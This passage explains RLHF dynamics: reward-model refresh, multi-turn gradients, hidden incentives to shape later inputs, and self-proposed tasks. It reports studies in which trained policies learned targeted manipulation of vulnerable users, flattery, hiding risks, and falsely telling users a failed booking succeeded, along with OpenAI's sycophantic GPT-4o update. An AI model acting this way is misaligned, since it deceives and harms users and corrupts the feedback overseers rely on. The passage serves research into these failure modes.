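Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains became small after the third round. The first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. With later reward models, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold reward at that divergence. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, but also gave it four times as much data by the end. Using only the latest labels worked less well but still clearly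 beat the first round, which suggests fresh responses help even when the number of labels stays the same.

Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Runs that continued from the previous policy did worst. They over-optimised in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward staying at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses, which leaves the better reward model few alternatives to reinforce. This counts against the optimistic estimate from 2022, which assumed that training would continue from the last policy. Larger models may recover more easily, however.

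New labels also can't correct errors in the labelers' judgment. Ziegler and colleagues found that their online policies mostly copied whole sentences from the text they were meant to summarise. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of TL;DR posts. The researchers had asked labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Collecting more labels from the same people would reinforce the copying. Experiments with a gold model can't reveal this problem, because they treat the gold model's judgments as correct.

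Because human labels are expensive, other researchers update the reward model without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's changing internal states as an extra input. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) adjusts the reward model during training using groups of the policy's current responses. These methods may keep the scores more consistent, but they have no new human judgments to correct a preference the reward model learned wrongly.

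### Conversations and tools

In a conversation, the policy's response affects the user's next message. Let hₜ be the whole conversation up to and including the user's message in turn t, and let U be the probability of the user's next message given everything before it. The probability of a conversation with K turns is

P_θ(τ) = D(x₁) × π_θ(y₁|h₁) × U(x₂|h₁, y₁) × π_θ(y₂|h₂) × … × π_θ(y_K|h_K)

The same formula describes a task with tools, where each yₜ is what the policy writes before a tool runs, such as a search query, and U is the probability of the tool's output.

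U doesn't contain θ, so it drops out of the gradient just as D(x) does:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π_θ(yₜ|hₜ)], with Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_K

Training therefore needs only real or simulated replies and tool outputs, not their probabilities. The mask that removes the prompt's tokens from the calculation also removes the tokens of these replies and outputs. Gₜ leaves out rewards from before turn t because the response yₜ can't change them, so on average they would contribute nothing to the gradient, like a baseline.

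U disappears from the gradient as a factor, but it still determines which replies follow each response, and therefore the later rewards in Gₜ. Suppose a conversation begins with A. After a good response, the user asks more questions as hard as A, on which the policy's average reward is 0.4. After a bad response, the user gives up on the hard subject and asks questions as easy as B, on which the average is 0.8. The table gives the average gradient for the logit of the first response.

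| Later questions included in the reward | Total after a good first response | Total after a bad first response | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.05 |

When the total reward includes three later questions, training makes the bad response more likely, because that response leads to easier questions. This happens as long as bad first responses tend to come before higher totals in the sampled conversations, even if the policy doesn't predict the user's behaviour.

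Developers often want to add up rewards over turns. A clarifying question might get no reward by itself but lead to a much better answer, and a search query is useful only for what the policy does with the results. The gradient has no separate terms for helpful and harmful influence on later messages, so only the rewards can distinguish them.

### An argument for one-step rewards

Standard RLHF avoids this incentive. If prompts come from a fixed dataset and each response receives credit only for its own reward, the gradient contains no term for a response's effect on later prompts. A prompt can still include earlier turns of a conversation, as long as they are stored text. This setup is the first row of the table above.

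*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether rewarding only the present step removes the incentive to influence later inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by modeling its readers more accurately or by making them more predictable. An incentive is "hidden" if influencing later inputs would improve performance but the algorithm doesn't learn to do it.

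One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a program that always defects averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should defect, so frequent cooperation suggests that training has reinforced influencing the future.

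REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost always defected when it used only the immediate reward. This supports the argument about RLHF, which uses methods from the same family. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate put themselves in better positions and survived the selection, so large populations often learned to cooperate even though each program still trained on its immediate reward.

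Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed even without selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current and previous moves tended to be the same, so its estimates credited the current cooperative move with some of the benefit of the earlier one. A one-step reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the incentive stays hidden, because that also depends on the learning algorithm and any selection around it.

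A developer could introduce a similar selection by training several models with one-step rewards and releasing the one whose users returned most often. That choice would favour models that influence users' later behaviour, even though RLHF's gradient updates would not.

To fix this, the researchers moved each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another program received the benefit of its influence. This brought cooperation close to normal levels in most of the simple tests. It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers built the simulation on the assumption that recommendations change readers' interests, so it shows how training can exploit such an effect but not how strong the effect is among real readers.

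Removing the incentive also doesn't stop the policy from influencing people by accident. A dataset usually stays fixed only until the developer collects the next one. Suppose users return with a probability equal to the policy's success rate on their requests. After one round, A's share of the requests falls from 75% to 60%, and the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.56 although the policy hasn't improved. Gradient updates didn't cause this shift, but the next training run would give less weight to the people the policy served badly.

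### Influencing the person who gives the reward

The argument for one-step rewards applies only to effects on later prompts. A response can also affect the person who scores it, and the gradient fully reflects any resulting change in the score.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the latest policy talked to the simulated users, another language model supplied the users' feedback, and the researchers trained the policy with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback.

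Two of the four tasks had a single turn. In one, users described a harmful desire to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and some rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use. In the other, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The policy learned these behaviors even though the opening messages came from a fixed set, the reward covered one step, and there was no later prompt to influence.

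The other two tasks had two turns. In one, the user asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the advice, and gave feedback that depended on how the experience felt. The policy learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead and give good ratings later. This is the effect of Gₜ in the conversation formula. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in this task was unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out pleasant. In the other task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the policy learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

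When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this policy from the original model. Paid labelers are less exposed to such targeting, because a stored prompt normally contains no information about who will rate the response.

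Common precautions worked only partly. Adding safety data had little effect in the therapy task, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking policy stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

Longer conversations should give the policy more opportunities for influence, but policies trained on conversations of up to ten steps were not clearly more harmful than those trained on one or two. The researchers found training on the longer conversations unstable and suspect that their method was too weak to optimise over so many steps, so the result is poor evidence that long conversations are safe. All the users were simulated, but the researchers cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF made models better at misleading real people about whether an answer was correct.

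OpenAI had a related problem with feedback from real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had used an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the update combined several changes, the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It is evidence that a policy can learn to please its raters, but not that it can learn to influence their later prompts.

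### When the model writes its own prompts

In some recent methods, the policy writes the prompts as well as the responses. The prompt probability then depends on θ. With q_θ(x) for the probability that the model writes prompt x, the joint probability is q_θ(x) × π_θ(y|x), and the gradient of the expected reward gains a term:

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) × (∇log q_θ(x) + ∇log π_θ(y|x))]

The new term makes prompts that lead to high rewards more likely. Suppose the model in the running example writes A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and has one logit for choosing A over B. The gradient for that logit is 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.075, so training shifts the model towards B, the easier prompt. If this continued, the model would write only B, which is the shortcut that a fixed D ruled out in the second section.

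A developer therefore needs a different reward for writing prompts. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. The solver gets a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's average success rate on the task, or zero if the attempts all succeed or all fail.

If the solver makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

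(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this gives about 0.58 for A and 0.20 for B, so training now favours the harder prompt. A task the solver gets right 5% of the time earns about 0.29, because all eight attempts usually fail. The expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy to earn much, so training moves the proposer towards harder ones.

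The reward for difficulty is useful only if the tasks have reliable answers. In *Absolute Zero*, the model writes a short program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to get the correct output. The executor rejects programs that fail to run or give different outputs on repeated runs. The solver must then predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that matches a set of examples. To keep the tasks varied, the proposer's prompt includes some earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one.

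Zhao and colleagues report average gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on programming and mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. These models had already learned a lot from human-written code, and the method relies on a program that can check every answer. If a learned reward model judged the answers instead, a proposer could also earn rewards by finding prompts on which the reward model makes mistakes.
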